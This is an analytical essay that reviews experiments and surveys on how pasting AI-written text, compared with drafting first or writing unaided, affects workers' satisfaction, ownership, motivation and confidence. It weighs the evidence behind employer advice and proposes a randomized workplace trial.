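After the first task, pasters rated their enjoyment and satisfaction with the outcome up to 29% higher than people who wrote manually. Penn State doesn't report which rating was 29% higher or how large the other difference was. On the measure with the 29% difference, the manual writers' average was no more than about 78% of the scale's maximum, or 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, because the pasters' average couldn't exceed the maximum.

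Everyone wrote the second text without AI. Enjoyment and outcome satisfaction both dropped sharply among people who had pasted AI output for the first text, and their outcome satisfaction ended up 21% below that of people who had written both texts manually. This is the largest loss Penn State reports, slightly larger than the loss of ownership. Penn State gives no figure for enjoyment after the second task, so it may have fallen below the manual writers' level or only back to it.

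Penn State says collaborative use "buffered against this drop", which could mean that the collaborators' satisfaction fell less or didn't fall at all. Penn State also doesn't report whether their satisfaction had risen after the first task. If it hadn't, they had no earlier gain to lose when they no longer had the AI.

### An earlier rise

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Noy and Zhang, also found that professionals enjoyed pasting AI output. In early 2023, the researchers gave 453 professionals two writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and delicate emails. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and learned that they could use it for the second. This group enjoyed the tasks more than the control group did, by 0.5 standard deviations. They also took 40% less time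 and got better grades, which raised their bonuses, so some of their enjoyment may have come from earning more in less time.

Most of these participants more or less pasted in ChatGPT's answer, though nobody had told them to. A third reported submitting its first answer unedited. Another 53% reported editing it, but they were active for an average of only 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text.

Nikolova and colleagues describe this result as a gain in job satisfaction that disappeared after two weeks. Noy and Zhang report enjoyment of the tasks, though under a heading that mentions job satisfaction. They add that "these effects disappeared" in surveys two weeks and two months later. That phrase follows a passage that also covers people's concern, excitement and optimism about AI, so it may not refer to enjoyment.

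Even if the rise in enjoyment did fade, that wouldn't show that people tire of AI. Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used ChatGPT at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. That gap of 16 percentage points was down from at least 60 during the experiment. If the enjoyment came from using ChatGPT, the difference in enjoyment between the groups should have shrunk to about 0.13 standard deviations or less. A follow-up with about 417 people would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of that size.

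### When approving AI's work is unsatisfying

The students in an experiment by Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, got much less pleasure from leaving the writing to AI. All 285 took part in a two-day study, writing a 1,000-word story without AI on the first day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the second. For the second story, the researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three arrangements:

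| Arrangement | What the student did | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | Accepted or rejected output, without adding ideas | Idea, outline, draft and editing |
| Human Creativity | Idea and outline, then accepted or rejected output | Draft and editing |
| Copilot | Worked with ChatGPT at every stage | Worked with the student at every stage |

On the second day, students who only confirmed ChatGPT's output were the least satisfied with the writing process and found it less flexible and less effective than the other two groups did. Completion times were similar in all three groups, so confirming the output saved them no time. In essays they wrote afterwards, they expressed less pride in their stories, and one student felt "super removed from the content of the story".

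Hosanagar and Ahn's abstract refers to "satisfaction losses", but they describe their detailed results more cautiously. Among the students who only confirmed, ratings of flexibility fell from 5.10 to 4.31 out of 7 between the two days. For these students' overall satisfaction with the process, Hosanagar and Ahn report only that it "did not improve". The study's main method compares how much each group's ratings changed from the first day to the second, and by that method the confirmers' disadvantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence that confirming is less satisfying than the alternatives therefore comes mostly from the second-day ratings.

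The two studies make different comparisons, so these results don't necessarily contradict the rise that Penn State reports. Penn State compares pasters with people who wrote without AI. Hosanagar and Ahn compare three groups that all used AI, with no group writing the second story unaided. Pasting could easily be more satisfying than writing alone and less satisfying than working with AI. Penn State doesn't report the matching comparison, between Lee and colleagues' passive and collaborative groups. Hosanagar and Ahn also asked about satisfaction with the process, whereas Lee and colleagues asked about satisfaction with the outcome.

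The tasks also differed. Many people would happily let AI write an office announcement, but inventing a story is the enjoyable part of writing one, and the confirmers had to leave that to ChatGPT. Each session lasted 105 minutes, a long time to spend accepting and rejecting ChatGPT's ideas, whereas Lee and colleagues' participants finished both tasks in under half an hour.

The age of the model probably mattered too. Students complained that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote "generic" and "flat" stories, and raters found the confirmers' second stories less interesting than those the confirmers had written alone. A newer model might have written stories the students liked. Hosanagar and Ahn attribute the differences in satisfaction to people's desire for agency and creative ownership, so they expect the differences to persist as AI improves, but they tested only one model.

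*If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* (Mei, Brewis and colleagues, 2025) helps narrow down the reasons, because its experiment was short and included people who wrote without AI. The researchers gave 225 students at British universities ten minutes to write about 100 words on uses for a printer that could print anything in 2097. Before the task, students rated how much they enjoyed typical creative writing, and afterwards they rated how much they had enjoyed writing this piece. Enjoyment fell among most of those who had to use ChatGPT and hardly changed among those who couldn't use it. Most of the ChatGPT users were fairly passive, with 27% relying on it entirely and 47% making changes to its output.

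So people may not enjoy handing the writing to AI, even when the task is short and the comparison group works unaided. The kind of task seems to matter more. Carson and colleagues' participants, who were also describing creative work, reported less intrinsic motivation for work they had made with AI than for work they had made alone (4.08 against 4.93 out of 7 in the first study). They also recalled fewer positive feelings, such as pride and inspiration.

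Mei and colleagues found one exception. Native English speakers who had used ChatGPT before didn't enjoy the task any less with it. Many professionals in 2026 resemble this group, which might help explain why pasting didn't make the task less enjoyable for Lee and colleagues' participants. But the group had only 53 students, split between two conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a fall in their enjoyment.

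### Why the second text disappointed

Yin attributes the initial enjoyment to how little effort it took to do the task well, and thinks this makes people reluctant to go back to writing manually. This is a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience against the one before it, here a harder task against an easy one, as when lukewarm water feels cold after hot water. The pasters might instead have compared their own text with the AI's better text, lost confidence in their writing, or resented losing a useful tool, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

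| Possible cause | Rating that should fall most | Effect on the collaborative group |
|---|---|---|
| The second task is harder than the first | Enjoyment | Smaller fall, because drafting was also work |
| The second text is worse than the AI's | Outcome satisfaction | A fall, because AI had improved their first text |
| Pasting lowered their confidence | Outcome satisfaction, especially among the least confident | Little or no fall |
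| Losing the tool is annoying | Enjoyment | A fall, because they lost it too |

The collaborators' milder reaction is some evidence against two explanations for the fall: annoyance at losing the tool and comparison with a better text. They had lost the same tool after seeing what it could do for their writing. However, they had used AI only to polish a draft, so they had less to miss. Their first text was also partly their own, so the second may not have looked much worse.

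The study's design makes it hard to tell whether a harder task or lost confidence caused the falls, since collaborators would be expected to suffer less under either explanation. Comparing the size of the falls in enjoyment and satisfaction would help, but Penn State doesn't report the fall in enjoyment. Lee and colleagues could also check whether the pasters with the least confidence were the least satisfied with their second text. The direction of cause would still be unclear, because disliking a text may lower the writer's confidence.

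Researchers could have some participants paste a clumsy AI text, which would also help to explain the loss of confidence. If these participants' satisfaction still dropped, comparison with a better text couldn't be the reason. To test whether annoyance caused the drop, researchers could tell half the participants at the start that AI would be available only once, because people are less likely to resent losing something they never expected to keep.

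Other studies give limited support to the idea that people are disappointed because their own work looks worse than the AI's. Noy and Zhang showed 30% of their ChatGPT group the texts they had written by hand for the first task, and let them use ChatGPT to improve those texts. Of these participants, 19% replaced their text with ChatGPT's, 17% used ChatGPT to edit their own, and 64% left their work alone, although some may just have wanted to finish.

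*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a board-game experiment, found the opposite pattern. The 111 players who had AI's help finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for the 100 players without it. When the first group played without AI, they did about as well as the others but rated their own success higher. If they had judged themselves against what they had achieved with AI, those ratings should have been lower. However, players can use a game's score to judge how well they did, whereas someone who has written an announcement has no score and may compare it with the last one instead.

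Another possible explanation is that the pasters wrote worse second texts, because they put in less effort or had had no warm-up. Their lower satisfaction would then be an accurate judgement of their work.

### Boredom after AI

The largest study of people returning to unaided work is *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It consisted of four online experiments with a total of 3,562 participants. They did two tasks in a row, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review for a subordinate. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and worked alone on the second, while others worked alone on both. When people moved from AI to working alone, they felt more in control, but their intrinsic motivation fell and they became more bored.

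News reports usually say that motivation fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20%. Those figures are averages across the studies. They come from an article that the researchers wrote for *Harvard Business Review*, which the American Association for Physician Leadership has republished as *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*. Braun (2025) repeats the figures in a *Fortune* report, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, without mentioning that they are averages. The abstract of the scientific paper gives no percentages.

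The larger percentage doesn't necessarily mean a larger change in points. In an invented example on a scale from 1 to 7, motivation falls 11%, from 5.0 to 4.45, and boredom rises 20%, from 2.5 to 3.0. Motivation has changed by 0.55 points and boredom by 0.5.

These percentages also can't be compared directly with Penn State's 21%. Wu and colleagues describe a change between the first task and the second, while the 21% is a gap between groups. If ChatGPT made the first task unusually pleasant, people's motivation would drop on the second even if it fell only to everyone else's level. Penn State's comparison rules out this explanation for outcome satisfaction, because the former pasters ended up less satisfied than the manual writers. Checking it for motivation and boredom would require both groups' ratings after the second task, which neither the abstract nor the article gives.

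Wu and colleagues' explanation for the boredom has a gap. They suggest that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most stimulating, and that people feel the contrast when they go back to working alone. But if AI had made the first task duller, the second should have seemed more interesting by comparison. The contrast would produce boredom only if the task with AI had been more enjoyable, as it was for participants who pasted AI output in Lee and colleagues' study. A loss of control can't directly explain the boredom either, since people felt more in control after they stopped using AI.

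One of the experiments also included people who switched from working alone to working with AI. Their motivation fell too, Gülen (2025) reports in *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?*, an article on the technology news site Dataconomy. If contrast with an easier task fully explained the loss of motivation, these people's motivation should have risen when their work became easier.

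Wu and colleagues' study raises doubts about whether collaborating with AI protects people, but the strength of those doubts depends on what the participants did. The study describes them as collaborating with AI, which may mean only that they had ChatGPT for the task. If they behaved like Noy and Zhang's professionals, many of them pasted its output, whereas Lee and colleagues' collaborative group had to write a draft first.

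It is also possible that both results hold for people who draft first. The buffering in the Penn State study applies to satisfaction with the text, while Wu and colleagues measured motivation and boredom. A personnel officer who drafts an announcement and has AI polish it may be happy with the next one she writes alone, yet find it more tedious to write.

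## From a half-hour task to advice for employers

Yin thinks companies should do more than ask staff to use AI to get more done. The reasons Yin gave Penn State amount to an argument:

1. Pressure to be productive encourages passive use.
2. Passive use harms people's relationship with their work.
3. The harm lasts.
4. Collaborative use avoids it.
5. Employers should therefore do more than ask staff to use AI to be productive.

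The experiment tested whether pasting AI output does harm and whether drafting first avoids it. It didn't test whether pressure makes people paste, and it followed participants for only half an hour, so much of the case for changing workplace policy has to come from other evidence.

### Whether pressure leads to pasting

Many workers feel pressure to use AI. According to HRTech Cube's *AI Boosts Output Demands, 3 in 10 Workers Report Higher Load*, 60% of workers in one survey said that managers expected or required them to use it, and 45% said that managers mentioned AI when assigning extra work. In SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), people early in their careers reported the most pressure (45%). They also have the least past work to reassure them that they can write without AI. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, adds that employees exaggerate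 how much AI has helped them, so a manager who asks whether it is helping may not get an accurate answer.

Yin makes a narrower claim, that people under pressure paste because it saves time. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, make a similar argument about low-effort AI work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to sort it out. Of the 1,150 American employees they surveyed, 53% admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. The researchers blame overwork and vague orders to use AI. In their survey, 41% of employees said their leaders had encouraged AI use without detailed instructions, but the researchers don't report whether those employees sent more of this work than others.

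Better evidence comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese medical-device company. The company gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant and, when few used it, ordered each of them to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay. The order got people to try the assistant, and about 40% of employees used it for the first time over the next two months. It also led to many useless queries. Among employees who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries, and 31% of all queries were either repeats or unrelated to work.

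Three months later, headquarters halved the target, but branches adopted the change at different times, and 15 kept the old target to the end of the year. Gong and colleagues compared branches that had switched with those that hadn't. The lower target cut usage by 29 queries per employee per month, about 26 of which were repeats or off-task. Useful queries hardly changed, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. Branches did not switch at random, so better-run ones may have switched sooner, though sales in both groups had followed similar trends before the change.

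This company set a quota for chatbot queries, not for more output, and its employees met it in the easiest way they could find, by typing junk. Yin expects roughly the same of people whose employers ask only for productivity, although typing junk into a chatbot is different from pasting its answers into a report.

An experiment with a time limit gives Yin's claim less support. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people on Prolific to play city councillors and use seven documents to write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. Some had 10 minutes and others 30, and most had a chatbot for at least part of that time. Of the chatbot users, 8 of the 139 with 10 minutes pasted from the chatbot, compared with 20 of the 151 with 30 minutes, the opposite of what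 we would expect if haste makes people paste. But nobody could finish early, so pasting saved them less than it would save an employee with other work to do.

Fortune (2026) reports that in surveys by the software company WalkMe, the share of American workers who admit to passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. This also seems to count against Yin, but it may not mean that people paste less, because they can paste openly and have less reason to hide it as AI use becomes normal.

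Pressure can also come from colleagues. In *Is AI giving employees a distaste for effort?* (Dunham, 2026), Steven Shaw, a marketing researcher at King's College London, says someone who over-relies on AI may look better on paper than a colleague who uses more of their own judgement, which can start "a bit of an arms race". He also thinks people who are rewarded for accepting AI's answers gradually make a habit of it. Gabriella Kellerman of Boston Consulting Group is less worried. She told Dunham she had seen over-reliance on AI for specific tasks but no general distaste for effort.

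Some people will paste AI output even without pressure, as most of Noy and Zhang's professionals more or less did. This weakens Yin's first premise, but it doesn't give employers a reason to do nothing. Easing the pressure won't be enough to stop staff who would paste anyway.

### Being told to paste, and pasting what

Lee and colleagues told the passive group to copy AI output. An employee who chooses to paste it might be pleased to have saved half an hour, while a participant following instructions might feel they were only transcribing. Or the employee might feel worse because, unlike the participants, she wasn't told to do it.

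Researchers could separate these possibilities by first asking participants how they would like to do the task. They would then tell a random half of those who prefer pasting that they may do as they wish, and the other half that they have been assigned to paste. Both groups would prefer pasting and would paste, so they would differ only in their sense of having chosen it.

Participants also had no boss judging their work. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments by Samuel Meyers and colleagues in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They trusted it 68% of the time if the employee hadn't used AI and 24% if the employee had. Employees who paste AI output may therefore worry about being found out, which could make the harm greater at work than in the Penn State and USC study.

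The effect of pasting probably also depends on the text. A personnel officer probably loses more by pasting a letter to a bereaved colleague than a notice about the car park. Penn State doesn't report separate results for routine and demanding texts. If pasting lowered meaning by 2% for routine texts and 18% for demanding ones, an even mixture would still average 10%, and the best advice would be to let people paste routine texts.

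Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, make a similar distinction in a Bank of Korea survey of 5,512 workers. They asked whether each task gave people fulfilment or a sense of achievement. They argue that workers can gain when AI takes over unfulfilling tasks, even if they produce no more. If AI takes over fulfilling tasks, workers may spend more of their time on drudgery.

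HR Dive cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 67% of regular AI users reported greater job satisfaction. This may not apply to staff who copy-paste AI output, because regular users include people who draft first. The survey may also overstate how much staff in general like AI, because people who dislike it are less likely to become regular users.

### How long the harm lasts

Penn State's suggestion that the losses "cannot be easily undone" is based on one text that participants wrote without AI, minutes after the first task. The losses might have faded after a night's sleep or a week of ordinary work. Yin's forecast of long-term alienation goes even further beyond the evidence, since nobody in the experiment pasted AI output day after day.

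Whether small losses build up depends on how much of each one survives until the next. Suppose that a day of pasting lowers confidence by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and that a fixed share of any loss remains the next morning. The total loss then settles at:

long-run loss = 0.5 / (1 − share remaining)

If 10% of the loss remains overnight, the total settles at about 0.56 points, hardly more than after one day. If 80% remains, it reaches 2.5 points, enough to make a confident writer doubtful. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because it measured what remained after minutes. The calculation also assumes that the hundredth paste causes as large a loss as the first, which seems unlikely if people get used to pasting.

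One study did follow employees for a year. Wen, Lei and Liu (2025), in *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects*, surveyed 1,108 people in June 2024, December 2024 and June 2025. They measured dependence on AI in the first survey, confidence at work in the second, and engagement in the first and third. Among people who started equally engaged, those one standard deviation higher in dependence were 0.36 standard deviations less engaged a year later. They were also 0.38 standard deviations less confident in the second survey, and this lower confidence statistically accounted for about 40% of the link between dependence and engagement.

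These associations are sizeable and point in the direction Yin would expect. But the dependence scale, which Wen and colleagues adapted from one for smartphone addiction, includes statements such as "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence". An anxious employee who drafts every word first could therefore score higher than a calm one who pastes everything. Anxious people may also be less confident and less engaged for reasons unrelated to AI. Wen and colleagues measured confidence only once, so they can't show that anyone's confidence fell, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

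Their results for the amount of use are more reassuring. After adjustment for dependence, people who used AI for longer each day were slightly more confident and engaged (0.06 standard deviations for each). Average engagement also rose a little over the year among both men and women. These findings are the opposite of what one would expect if AI use in general were making people feel alienated, though most of these employees used it for half an hour a day or less.

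People may also adapt. For a doctoral dissertation at the University of Vienna, *The Human Factor in AI Integration*, Francis Xavier (2025) had 427 professionals in Britain and Mexico make business decisions with and without AI support, and measured their sense of autonomy on the first and third days. Francis Xavier writes in the abstract and discussion that autonomy dipped at first, especially among men, and recovered as people got used to the AI. But in the summary of the same study, Francis Xavier reports that autonomy declined significantly with repeated use and doesn't mention a recovery.

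If the recovery is real, first reactions to AI may be a poor guide to later ones, and Lee and colleagues measured only first reactions. But the recovery was observed over only three days, in participants who were weighing AI's advice about budgets, not pasting its prose. Confidence did not change in the same way as autonomy. Mexican participants became more confident in their creative ability as they used the AI repeatedly, while British participants' confidence stayed flat or fell slightly.

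*Optimized but Unowned* provides the clearest sign of a lasting effect. After two weeks, people given AI-written goals were less likely to have acted on at least two of them than people who had written their own. They also reported much less commitment to the goals (*d* = 1.19). This suggests that having AI write a text can still affect what people do about it two weeks later, but it doesn't show a carry-over effect, in which any detachment would spread to whatever they write next.

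### What drafting first costs

Evidence that collaborative use avoids the harm is mixed. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, people who drafted first gave ratings close to those of people who wrote manually, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest drop. Ma and colleagues found lower ownership in every group that used AI, including the one that directed its analysis step by step. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports a similar result with 176 people. AI writing help reduced their workload without much changing the quality of their texts, but it lowered their sense of ownership, even when the AI acted as a writing coach.

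Drafting first could still be the best way to use AI if people have time for it. Zhi and colleagues gave some participants the chatbot only in the last third of the session, so they had to start without it. The researchers scored the essays mainly by counting valid arguments and references to the documents.

| When the chatbot was available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes |
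|---|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people who started alone and got the chatbot late wrote the worst essays, significantly worse than those who had it from the start. With 30 minutes, starting alone seemed to produce better essays, but chance could explain the differences. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered less of what they had read than those who never had it. Late access also made essays less one-sided than having no chatbot, because some people used it to find arguments for the other side.

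If pressure makes people paste AI output, employers who tell them to draft first without easing that pressure could get worse work. People would run out of time before AI could help.

In a hypothetical example of how much time is at stake, a personnel officer writes 20 texts a week, of which 15 are routine notices and 5 need skill.

| Way of working | Minutes per text | Total per week |
|---|---|---|
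| Paste everything | 5 | 1 h 40 min |
| Plan each text, let AI write it | 12 | 4 h |
| Draft everything first, then refine with AI | 25 | 8 h 20 min |
| Write everything without AI | 30 | 10 h |
| Paste the notices, draft the skilled texts first | 5 or 25 | 3 h 20 min |
| Automate the notices with a one-minute check, draft the skilled texts first | 1 or 25 | 2 h 20 min |

Drafting everything first takes 6 hours 40 minutes a week longer than pasting, a sixth of a 40-hour week. Suppose replacing her would cost half a year's pay. To recover its cost through lower turnover alone, the policy would have to reduce her chance of quitting in a given year by an implausible 33 percentage points. Drafting only the skilled texts first takes 1 hour 40 minutes a week longer than pasting everything, so a reduction of about 8 points would cover the cost. A smaller reduction would be enough if drafting also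 improved the texts or kept up her skills.

The employer may lose less than these figures suggest, because saved time doesn't always become extra output. Korean workers who had used AI in the past week told Suh and Oh that it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The correlation between the time they saved and the change in their output was almost zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that people mostly took the gain as leisure on the job. Workers probably estimated both quantities roughly, which would weaken any correlation. But if Suh and Oh are right, much of the time spent drafting first would come out of employees' breaks rather than their output, so they may not welcome the rule.

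### Other policies

In the example, planning first takes less than half as long as drafting first. The best evidence for planning first is indirect. Joshi and Vogel's participants felt more ownership when they wrote longer prompts, and Hosanagar and Ahn's students were more satisfied with the writing process when they supplied the idea and outline than when they only approved ChatGPT's work. But Hosanagar and Ahn had no group that wrote the second story without AI, so we can't tell from their result how much of the loss planning prevents.

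If a dull task such as the notice about the car park is fully automated, nobody has to paste in a text they didn't write and put their name to it, though someone still has to answer for it if it is wrong. Wen and colleagues similarly recommend giving repetitive operations to AI and keeping strategy, design and client communication for people, but they didn't test this. Suh and Oh found that workers who saved time tended to be more satisfied even when their output stayed the same, though relatively few were clearly better off once the mix of tasks was taken into account. It is also hard to decide which tasks are dull, since a trainee may learn to write by drafting the notices that bore a manager.

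If the carry-over effect is real, it strengthens the case for full automation over pasting, because pasting even trivial texts could affect more important work. Someone who pastes three notices before lunch might feel less capable when she starts a difficult letter in the afternoon.

Some employers already keep certain tasks free of AI. Tangermann reports that the chief executive of a technology recruiting company banned AI-written internal messages after staff flooded her with them. Her aim was to get better messages, but such a rule would also give people regular practice, which Bandura's account of mastery suggests should help maintain their confidence. But switching from AI to unaided work can be unpleasant. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, participants who had pasted AI output were less satisfied with the text they then wrote alone, and Wu and colleagues found that people became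 more bored after the same kind of switch. A ban would therefore probably work better where people don't paste AI output for the rest of the day.

Leaving the choice to workers respects the differences between them, and they know better than head office which tasks they care about. Niederhoffer and colleagues found that people with a sense of competence and control over AI were half as likely to produce low-effort AI work. This is a correlation, and competent people may do better work anyway. Free choice also has limits. Hardly any of the medical-device company's staff tried its assistant until they had to, and if Shaw is right about the arms race, people may paste because their colleagues do. Workers would have much choice only if managers didn't penalise them for taking longer to write a better letter.

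No workplace trial of these policies has measured confidence, ownership and meaning. The most modest advice, that employers shouldn't treat the amount of AI use as a goal, has the best support. It comes mainly from Gong and colleagues, and it would hold even if pasting had no lasting effect on how people feel.

### A trial that could settle it

A useful trial would randomly assign whole teams, because colleagues copy one another's habits and compare their output. Half the teams would keep their usual workload targets and half would get lower ones. In each group, half the teams, chosen at random, would have to draft skilled texts themselves before using AI, and the rest could work as they liked. Comparing the targets would test whether pressure leads people to paste AI output, and comparing the drafting rules would test Yin's remedy. The trial would also show whether drafting first works only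 when people have time for it.

The teams would agree in advance which texts count as skilled. After a month of measurement to establish a baseline, the policies would run for at least six months. Each part of the argument needs its own measure:

| Measure | How to collect it | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Passive use | Logs of pasted AI text and later edits | Whether lower targets reduce pasting |
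| Quality | Graders who don't know the team's policy | Whether drafting first improves work or delays it |
| Confidence, ownership and meaning | The same short questionnaire every month | Whether losses fade, persist or grow |
| Unaided skill | A text written without AI at the start and end | Whether lower confidence is accurate |
| Staff turnover | Personnel records | Whether any harm costs the employer money |

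Staff who know that their employer counts every paste will start retyping the text instead, so an outside research team could hold the logs and give managers only averages. The researchers should also compare teams by the policy they received, whether or not they followed it, because the people who ignore a drafting rule may be the busiest or the least confident.

A trial would need roughly 1,100 people to detect an effect of *d* = 0.2 at the usual 80% power, if teams had eight members whose answers were only slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05). Even ignoring the similarity between teammates, detecting a fall in annual resignations from 15% to 12% would require following about 4,000 people for a year, so several employers would have to take part.

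Turnover is also worth the effort of measuring because, if pasting does alienate people, those it affects most may resign before the final questionnaire. The answers from the colleagues who remain would then make the policy look harmless.
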